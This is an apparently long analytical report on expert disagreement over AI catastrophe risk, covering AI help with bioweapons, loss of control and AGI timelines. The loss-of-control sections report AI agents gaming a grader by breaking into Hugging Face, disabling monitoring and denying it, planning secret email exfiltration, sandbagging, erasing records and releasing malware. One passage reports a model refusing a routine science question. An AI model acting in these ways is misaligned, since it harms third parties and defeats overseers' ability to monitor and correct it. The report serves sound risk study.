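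The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a virus that researchers use as a laboratory tool. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Almost nobody completed all three tasks, and AI made no clear difference. Parry and colleagues had collected predictions beforehand:

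| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist's prediction | 30% | 40% |
| Median prediction, all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The results amount to five people in the internet group and four in the AI group. The virologists' predictions were the furthest off, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

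The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely. The median forecaster expected AI to raise the success rate from 12% to 27%, a ratio of 2.25. The trial cannot rule out that ratio, but it does rule out a 27% success rate with AI. If a typical novice with AI had a 27% chance of success, the probability of seeing four or fewer successes among 77 people would be less than one in ten thousand.

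Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group would succeed. Only 6.6% did, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. They calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (which would raise the success rate to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* claims only "some confidence there was not a large effect".

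The trial comes closer to ruling out GovAI's scenario. A rough 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6 in favour of the AI group, which excludes a ten-point gain from AI. This result applies only to these models, these tasks and eight weeks of work. GovAI's assumption is about making a complete pathogen, which is harder than the trial's separate tasks.

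**Signs of a smaller effect.** In the AI group, 68.8% kept the cells alive to the required standard, compared with 55.3% in the other group. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

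An effect of that size would not produce the increase in the institute's forecasts. Even if the entire 0.3% annual risk came from novices like these, multiplying it by 1.42 would give 0.43%, and the top of the interval would give 0.8%. For the risk to reach 1.5%, AI would have to help much more in the laboratory, or help with other steps as well. The trial gave participants the equipment and materials, so it did not measure any help AI might offer in obtaining them.

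These conditions make the results hard to apply to a real attacker. Participants had two large advantages, a free laboratory and work already split into separate tasks, but an attacker may have more than eight weeks, previous training, or accomplices. One in fifteen beginners also completed the core tasks with only the internet. Evidence that AI adds little to people's abilities would be less reassuring if those abilities were already higher than assumed.

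### Why newer models may help more

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the trial's chat transcripts and lab notebooks to study a planning decision in the DNA task. Participants could make this decision entirely on a computer, where AI should have been most useful.

In the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials for the task, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggests that most failed because they lacked practical skill. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people began their last attempt with a workable plan.

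The success rate among people with a workable plan was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, rather than 12 out of 56, or 21%. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task. This is an upper estimate, since people who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that those without a workable plan might have failed even if they had been given one.

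They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. So part of the null result reflects errors that developers have since reduced. But this was one of three tasks, and better planning might not have helped people produce the virus. The researchers did not put new participants in a laboratory, so this analysis does not test their prediction of greater uplift.

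After learning the trial's results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' study expected only gradual improvement. They predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat of the trial and 11% in a 2030 repeat. They made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis. If a quarter of the AI group succeeded in a repeat, that would surprise the forecasters much more than the first result did.

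### Is practical skill the real barrier?

In *Tacit Knowledge*, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI argues that experts who focus on information overlook a bigger obstacle, which is tacit knowledge, the skills and judgement that come from practice and are hard to write down. Instructions for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, so Olvera thinks AI gives attackers more of what they could already get. Biologists learn by watching a mentor and failing repeatedly, much as surgeons and plumbers do. Students may need more than 50 attempts before they can reliably measure out a small amount of liquid.

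Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole protocol in weeks to months, but that learning to diagnose a new kind of failure takes years. They accept that the need for expert judgement is a barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. As evidence that ordinary laboratory skill is common, they cite the 7,500 students a year who enter an international competition to engineer biological systems.

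Those students have teachers and working laboratories, which an attacker in hiding would lack. Even so, the trial supports part of Jia and colleagues' case. Keeping cells alive is a classic example of a skill that people learn from a mentor, and more than half of the participants who had only the internet managed it without one. Most people in both groups failed the other two core tasks, as Olvera would expect, although Rodriguez and colleagues have shown that bad plans caused some of those failures.

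People who worry about AI's troubleshooting ability accept that expert judgement is scarce but think AI can now supply it. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, who helped write the Virology Capabilities Test, told TIME that failed bioweapon projects have often lacked the right expertise. The test includes questions about knowledge that scientists pass on to one another without writing it down. If a model can answer such questions better than most virologists, an attacker may no longer need a mentor. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialities.

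The best reply is that experts wrote the test questions and knew which details of a failed experiment were relevant. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Hindustan Times reports that novices who used AI on parts of the test averaged 28%, although recent models scored 55% or more alone. The novices' average was higher than the virologists', but much of the models' knowledge was missing from their answers. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

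This weakness may not last. Better models can ask for missing details, and people are getting more used to working with them. But some tasks may still require a person's manual skill and observation. Repeating the trial with current models, a longer deadline and proper training in how to use AI would change views on both sides. If hardly anyone with AI finished, Olvera's argument would be much stronger. If a third did, the case for a skill barrier would have to rest on the steps that the trial left out.

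### Skilled attackers and new pathogens

Besides any help it gives novices, AI could enable trained scientists to do more harm than they could without it. Anthropic distinguishes between these problems in its 2026 system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, by assessing help with known weapons separately from help with novel ones. Designing a novel weapon takes far more expertise than reproducing a known one, but it might spread or kill in ways that existing vaccines and treatments cannot stop.

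Hong and colleagues' trial tested beginners repeating established procedures, so it offers almost no reassurance about a capable team with new ideas. GovAI found that expected damage was higher in scenarios where AI also helps discover new viruses.

The most important systems for such work may be specialised ones that learn from genetic data. Hindustan Times reports in *Silicon meets DNA* that scientists at Stanford and the Arc Institute have used them to design complete genomes, 16 of which became viruses that infect and kill bacteria. These tools are hard to use without training, but general-purpose AI might make them somewhat easier. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can already carry out the first steps of working with these tools, and they recommend further tests of whether agents can design anything with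 them.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited", according to a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting on enikos.gr. The article adds that this may change as developers improve the models they build for biological research. It also reports that Anthropic blocked several attempts by people who may have wanted to use pathogens as weapons, and that some requests appeared to come from state laboratories. These cases are evidence that trained people have sought AI's help, but not that the help would have made a difference.

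### Would safeguards bring the risk back down?

Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons. A company may take such precautions even if it thinks its models are unlikely to help significantly, because the potential harm is too great to risk it. Its decision is therefore poor evidence that its models can give such help.

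The safeguards that experts found so effective in the July 2025 study were stricter than these. The experts assumed that developers would have to keep the most advanced models proprietary, so that nobody could download and modify them, and would protect them against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). They also assumed that major economies would legally require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

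The first of those conditions does not hold in the present market. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a small test in September 2026 in which a researcher asked several models a routine question about preparing clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while four leading open-weight models answered, and an expert rated two of their answers above the one from Claude Opus 5. The test shows that strict safeguards on one company's models can inconvenience legitimate scientists, who can switch to other models, as an attacker also could. It does not show that open models would help with an attack, because the question was harmless.

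Safeguards on closed models have gaps too. SFist reports that testers got past some of them with known jailbreaks, and that one expert compared the protections to a flimsy wooden fence. But even weak safeguards may stop people who lack persistence or skill, who are the people AI would help most.

DNA screening works whichever AI model an attacker uses. In late 2026, the United States imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave restrained praise, according to a Science article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. One country's rules provide less protection than the survey's 0.4% forecast depends on, because a buyer could order from a supplier elsewhere. The 0.4% is therefore a forecast of the risk if governments and developers add the missing safeguards, not an estimate of the current risk.

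### Do specialists and superforecasters agree?

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive has claimed that superforecasters and specialists mostly agree about biological risk but disagree about AI catastrophe in general. The group medians in the recent surveys support the claim about biological risk. In the July 2025 study, the generalist forecasters' results were similar to the experts'. GovAI also got similar medians from the six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed its model, though groups that small could agree by chance.

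In the institute's earlier tournament, held in 2022, participants estimated the chance that, by 2050, a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports median estimates of 1.5% from superforecasters and 8% from specialists. For pathogens that nobody had engineered, the medians were 1.7% and 5%. The specialists were also about three times as worried as the superforecasters about ordinary pandemics, so their concern was only partly about engineering. The comparison is fragile, because only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*

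The specialists' answers in 2022 are also hard to reconcile with those the institute published in 2025. An 8% chance by 2050 is about 0.3% a year, the same as the later experts gave for 2028. But the death of 1% of humanity would mean about 80 million deaths, 800 times the later threshold of 100,000. The earlier group may have expected the danger to grow after 2028, but it is just as likely that the institute surveyed specialists with different views the second time. Agreement between specialists and superforecasters may depend on which specialists the institute asks, and on whether the question is about a large epidemic in one year or a global disaster over decades.

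Medians also don't show most of the disagreement. Of the 77 people Parry and colleagues surveyed, a quarter put the risk for 2028 at 0.005% or less and a quarter put it at 1% or more, which is at least 200 times as high. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

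Their answers to hypothetical questions suggest why the change was small. When they imagined a new trial in which AI increased success fivefold, from 5% to 25%, their median risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. If AI multiplies the risk from novices by five and leaves the rest alone, the share *s* of the risk that comes from novices follows from

0.3 × (1 − s + 5s) = 0.7

which gives a third. Their answer for a trial with 50% success, 1.3%, implies nearly the same share. This is a simplification, but it fits a view in which most of the danger comes from accidents, trained people and organised groups.

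It would also explain why people's skill at predicting the trial had little connection with their views on the larger risk. The 15 forecasters who most accurately predicted how little AI would help beginners in the laboratory gave a median chance of an epidemic of 0.18% before they saw the results, not far below the median for the full group. The middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.01% to about 0.7%, a seventyfold difference.

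## How likely is it that people lose control of AI systems?

Unlike a biological attack, losing control of an AI system could happen without anyone intending it. Estimates of how likely this is to end in catastrophe range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contrasts the computer scientists Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years and puts it below 1%.

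Those figures are for the worst outcomes. Researchers also use "loss of control" for much smaller events, and part of the dispute is about which events the term covers.

### Three degrees of loss of control

To find out what people mean by the term, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed 130 publications. They compared events by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and by persistence (how hard it is to stop the AI system and the damage it has started). They distinguish three degrees:

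- A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is easy to contain. In one real case, a coding agent deleted a production database although its instructions were not to change anything.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. In one scenario, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, and hospitals and ports slow to a crawl before people slowly recover the systems.
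- Strict loss of control is permanent and affects everyone, as human extinction would.

Stix and colleagues count only the bounded and strict degrees as loss of control. They draw the line between deviations and these two degrees at $1.4 billion in damage, the US government's threshold for treating a cyberattack on data as a national-level event, adjusted for inflation.

Only 12 of the scenarios that Stix and colleagues found gave enough detail to estimate a cost. The estimates ran from $30 billion to $550 trillion. Eight scenarios were bounded and four ended in extinction, so the researchers infer that the term "loss of control" does not cover failures as small as those seen so far. Twelve scenarios are a small basis for that conclusion. The researchers also used the same cost figure for severity and persistence, so their comparison can't identify cases where the two differ, such as a program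 that nobody can remove but that does little damage.

They left out futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, because such futures are too uncertain. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count these futures as existential risks alongside extinction, as does AI Impacts' survey question.

Official definitions also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this includes a model that cheats on a test today. The definition in the international reports covers only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The same person could therefore put the probability of loss of control by 2030 at 100% under the European definition and 1% under the international one.

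The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. By that broad standard, loss of control already happens every day. The count depends on what people report, so it can rise with public attention as well as with the number of failures.

### The argument as a chain of steps

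The case for a permanent loss of control has four steps:

1. AI systems become capable enough to undermine human control.
2. Some of them pursue aims that people did not intend.
3. Safeguards fail to detect or stop them.
4. People cannot reverse the result.

For the first step, Bengio and colleagues list abilities such as carrying out long plans, deceiving people, recognising tests, evading monitoring, and copying oneself to other computers. In February 2026 they found only rudimentary forms of these, mostly in laboratories. They judged that AI systems could not yet work alone long enough to cause a loss of control, and could not reliably get past the identity checks needed to rent computing power.

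Ordinary training can give AI systems unintended aims. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to go to that location, not to collect the coin, and nobody could tell during training because both aims led to the same behaviour. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.

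Laboratory tests are also relevant to the third step. Models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about what they had done. Other models scored lower on tests of their abilities when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A sceptic can argue that researchers created these situations and detected the behaviour, but a worried researcher can respond that nobody would know about any cases that went undetected.

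There is the least evidence about the fourth step because nothing like it has happened. How easily an AI system could resist removal depends largely on where people use it. A customer service chatbot has few ways to do so, while a system that manages cloud computing could create new copies of itself. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may push companies to give AI systems more access and permissions before safeguards are ready.

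Suppose two researchers, Nadia and Piotr, estimate how likely each step is to happen this century, given that the earlier steps have happened. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Step | Nadia | Piotr |
|---|---|---|
| Systems become capable enough | 80% | 40% |
| Some pursue unintended aims | 70% | 25% |
| Safeguards fail | 60% | 20% |
| People cannot reverse the result | 60% | 20% |
| All four | 20% | 0.4% |

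Nadia and Piotr never differ by more than a factor of three on a single step, but their final answers differ by a factor of fifty. Agreeing on one step would not close that gap. If Piotr accepted Nadia's 80% for capabilities and kept his other estimates, his answer would only double, to 0.8%. Real groups can differ even more. In one exercise that brought worried and sceptical forecasters together, the two groups' median estimates were 20% and 0.12%.

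**The steps depend on one another.** An AI system that can deceive its way past its safeguards may also be harder to remove afterwards. Piotr can account for this only if he estimates the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, which is difficult for events nobody has seen. If he instead estimates each step on its own and multiplies the results, he can be badly wrong.

For example, suppose Piotr thinks there is a 15% chance that advanced AI is fundamentally hard to control. If it is, he gives each of the last three steps an 80% chance. If it isn't, he gives them chances low enough that his overall averages for those steps are still 25%, 20% and 20%. The probability of all four steps is then

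0.4 × (0.15 × 0.8³ + 0.85 × 0.153 × 0.094²) ≈ 0.03

or about 3%, nearly eight times his original answer, although his average for every step is the same. Almost all of the risk now comes from the possibility that control is fundamentally hard. Dependence can also reduce the risk. If an early failure frightens governments and companies into improving safeguards, the later steps become less likely.

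The number of steps can also affect the estimate. Someone who splits the argument into ten steps and gives each an 80% chance ends up at 11%, and people are often reluctant to give any uncertain step more than 90%. A chain of steps also covers only one route to the outcome. Stix and colleagues add another, "pure malfunctions", which are failures that have nothing to do with a system's aims. They expect these to happen occasionally even if researchers solve alignment.

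Stix and colleagues think it highly likely that society will eventually face a threat of bounded or strict loss of control. They don't predict when, or give a probability for any particular scenario. Even a small risk, if it stays constant, makes a harm almost certain given enough time, so their claim is compatible with a low risk in the next few decades.

### Which steps the experts doubt

Some of the most worried researchers base their concern on the difference in ability between people and future AI. Geoffrey Hinton told BBC radio in December 2024 that he saw a 10% to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years. He argued that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Stuart Russell similarly asked in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" On this view, the last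 two steps become much more likely once AI is capable enough.

Yoshua Bengio puts more emphasis on time and competition. He thinks developers need to slow down so that society can prepare safeguards, and he describes the races between countries and between companies as struggles for dominance (Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*). He worries partly that effective safeguards, even if possible, will come too late.

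In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that AI could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Such a takeover would be a bounded loss of control if people could eventually undo it. Amodei did not say how likely it was, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen in that time.

His colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. His estimate is considerably more pessimistic than the 10% from AI Impacts' median researcher, because it has a deadline and covers only extinction. Hubinger knows about models that outsiders have not seen, but he has also made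 a career of trying to prevent this outcome, so his view may not be typical of AI researchers.

LeCun doubts the first two steps. He has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence and that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have different reasons. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. According to a critical review, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the economy slowly and consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also predict that controlling AI will be a growing part of people's jobs. If they are right, organisations will have time to develop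 safeguards while adopting AI, so the third step is unlikely.

Some critics of the extinction argument still doubt that AI is under control. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. But she also warns that using today's AI models to operate nuclear systems could cause catastrophic failures, Mediafax reports. Such failures would be pure malfunctions in Stix and colleagues' terms.

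Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, likewise thinks that unreliability is enough to make AI dangerous. He argues in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026) that the issue is whether people can control the models, not how "powerful" they are. He says the models lack the common sense to refrain from harm, and that companies have given them access to the internet anyway. Khlaaf and Marcus could therefore give bounded loss of control a much higher probability than LeCun gives existential catastrophe, without accepting Hubinger's figure for catastrophe.

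### Are experts who know more about AI safety more worried?

Severin Field's survey tested whether some experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their familiarity with several concepts and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

Many respondents had little knowledge of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew the term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Similarly, 58% had never heard of "scalable oversight" or knew only the name. This term refers to methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people.

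The respondents' beliefs formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own, people could always switch them off, and others overstated catastrophic risks. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group therefore rejected the second and third steps of the chain. Overall, 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% thought these risks were generally overstated.

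Among people who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were also less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

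People may also learn the vocabulary of AI safety because they were already worried about AI. Safety researchers made up about 9% of respondents in Field's sample, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that also funded the survey. Their average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so the averages probably come from just seven people. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave an average of 1.57 to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

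This small group could have produced most of the correlation. Suppose the safety researchers rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, and the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.3. Field does not report these two figures, but they are plausible for a five-point scale. Even if familiarity made no difference to anyone's concern within either group, the correlation would be

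0.093 × 0.907 × 2 × (−1.76) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

where −1.76 is the difference in the two groups' average answers and 1.19 is the standard deviation of all the answers. Repeating the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the link remains.

Field also ran an experiment that could show whether reading warnings makes people more concerned or whether concerned people are more likely to read them. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. One short text may be too little to change people's views, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

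Estimates shifted more among a live audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard before and after a talk by Nate Soares on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The audience's median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Nine of the 15 people who had known only a little about the arguments raised their estimates. None of the ten self-described experts did, and two lowered theirs.

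Before the talk, people who knew more about the subject were no more worried than the others. This fits the selection explanation, since everyone there had chosen to attend and most were already concerned. But the newcomers' reaction shows that hearing the arguments can raise concern, at least in the short term and when one of their leading advocates presents them. Both explanations are probably partly true. Neither study shows that sceptics would change their minds if they read more, and the Harvard experts' answers give some reason to doubt it.

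### What AI agents did in 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test set by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had expected the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and some 700 cooperated in the intrusion (The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*). No person directed them to do this. They were trying to produce answers their automated grader would accept, and attacked Hugging Face to learn how it worked so that they could cheat more convincingly.

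Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure. It found no evidence that the agents altered its public models or datasets, and said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets (Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*). Some days later, agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. According to Platformer, OpenAI let three outside researchers (two from METR and one from Redwood Research) investigate for six days, and they published a 91-page report.

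Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which models had mistakenly had internet access during cybersecurity tests. Hindustan Times describes the outcomes:

- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into another organisation's system and saw personal details of a user, having tried unsuccessfully to abort.
- Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a fictional company but got into a real one with a similar name, where it copied user data and erased records.
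- A research model that Anthropic uses internally broke into accounts that had nothing to do with its test, then withdrew.
- Claude Mythos 5 put a package of malicious software online, and real systems installed it.

The New Indian Express adds that Google DeepMind and Meta have seen versions of such incidents too.

Other cases happened outside these tests. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal programming work had disabled or disrupted monitoring tools, and that one of them had later denied it. TV3's *DI agentai išjungė saugumo stebėseną* reports that OpenAI did not know whether the agents had followed instructions too eagerly or had some tendency to avoid oversight. In November, the company disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them.

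### Early loss of control or badly run tests?

Russell calls these events "significant loss of control". OpenAI called the Hugging Face intrusion a "warning shot" for itself and for the world (The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*). It also paused some of its training for two weeks. Khlaaf thinks the intrusion shows that OpenAI neglected basic engineering practices that could have prevented it. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she says that talk of autonomy or intent lets the company avoid responsibility and makes its products seem extremely powerful.

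Part of this argument is again about the definition:

| Definition of loss of control | Does the Hugging Face intrusion count? |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice, read literally | Yes: OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents |
| UN scientific panel: people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system | Yes, while it lasted |
| Bengio and colleagues: regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | No: OpenAI regained control |
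| Stix and colleagues: over $1.4 billion in damage and hard to contain | Almost certainly not: a deviation |

The sides also disagree about what caused the incidents. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis for alignment, and that these researchers expect the problem to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between these researchers and the cybersecurity community.

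Good evidence supports the security explanation. Both companies described unusual conditions, including reduced safeguards, weak boundaries and misconfigured environments, and neither was testing an ordinary consumer product (Tondapu, in *Is AI slipping beyond human control?*). Recorded Future adds that the agents mostly used techniques familiar from attacks by people. Better isolation might therefore have stopped them, whatever they were trying to do.

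But companies have to remove some safeguards to find out how dangerous a model can be. These tests will involve increasingly capable agents, in environments that people must configure correctly every time. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are almost inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If that applies here, better engineering can make such incidents rarer but can't eliminate them.

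The argument about whether AI systems have intentions matters less than it may seem. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and Tondapu points out that an AI agent can become difficult to control without having any ambition. Bengio and colleagues define dangerous abilities by what a system does, without assuming it is conscious. An agent that breaks into another company's systems to improve its test score is pursuing an aim that nobody intended, whether or not it wants anything in the human sense.

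The incidents are therefore evidence for the second and third steps of the chain. They say little about the fourth, since people regained control each time. Suppose they persuade Piotr to raise his estimate for unintended aims from 25% to 60% and his estimate for failed safeguards from 20% to 35%. His final answer becomes

0.4 × 0.6 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%, about four times as high as before but still far below Nadia's 20%. A reasonable sceptic could take the incidents seriously and still think permanent loss of control unlikely.

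The delay in detecting the agents is harder to dismiss. The New Indian Express reports that OpenAI detected an earlier phase only when the agents crashed a server, and that it took about two months, and Hugging Face's own disclosure, for the company to get a full picture. Exercises run in 2025 by the Institute for Security and Technology had already shown monitoring and response lagging well behind AI capabilities (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*). Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies have since moved quickly to lock systems down, but have not improved as quickly at detecting a loss of control.

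The October cases are much smaller than the Hugging Face intrusion, but they are a better test of the two explanations. The agents were doing programming work when they disabled the monitoring, so a misconfigured cybersecurity test can't explain what they did. If OpenAI finds that they misread their instructions, clearer instructions and stricter permissions may be enough to prevent a repeat. If it finds that they tend to avoid oversight, sceptics would have to raise their estimates of how likely unintended aims and failed safeguards are, and would have less reason to treat the two as independent.

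## How much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about the pace of AI?

The interim report named different expectations about how fast AI will advance as one reason researchers disagree. This can be tested because the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same experts how likely a catastrophe would be under both slow and rapid progress. Their answers suggest that beliefs about the next few years of progress can change a long-range forecast by a factor of about five, which is far less than the largest gaps between experts.

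### How far apart the dates are

In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercial system had to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

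The 2050 date also assumes that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of this at 80%. On that assumption, panellists gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall probabilities of about 20%, 40% and 60%, so the even-odds date would be in the late 2050s.

People who build AI usually expect human-level AI much sooner than others do. Murphy and colleagues found that leaders of the main AI companies predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, although Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in August 2025 that AGI might take five to ten years. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

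Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. They consider the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* the most detailed public case for AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it. The review is a useful guide to the arguments, though the researchers do not endorse any forecast in it.

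Some of the gap between 2028 and 2050 comes from definitions. An AI system could do OpenAI's research in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or tax adviser at their jobs, so it would not count as AGI under LEAP's definition. OpenAI's date is also a target rather than a forecast. But Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

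LEAP's experts disagreed about what recent AI progress implies for the coming years. One wrote that the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release did not justify expecting rapid progress over the next five years, and another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". A third thought the last three years of progress had been "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems.

Experts' professions don't seem to explain why their forecasts differ. Murphy and colleagues made 408 pairwise comparisons between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Only 32 showed a statistically significant difference, not many more than would be expected by chance. The groups were small, so the comparisons could have missed modest differences. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the common view that economists are sceptical about AI progress and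 people in the industry are optimistic.

### Why the dates differ

The main dispute is about scaling, which means improving models by training them with more computing power and data. So far, each doubling of these inputs has brought a fairly consistent improvement in how well models predict text. People who expect AGI soon see no reason for these gains to stop at any particular size. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun think that language models don't understand the physical world and can't plan, and that more training won't change this. Sarma and colleagues also cite an estimate that developers will run out of high-quality public text written by people between 2026 and 2032. Researchers don't know how much of the shortfall AI-generated text could fill.

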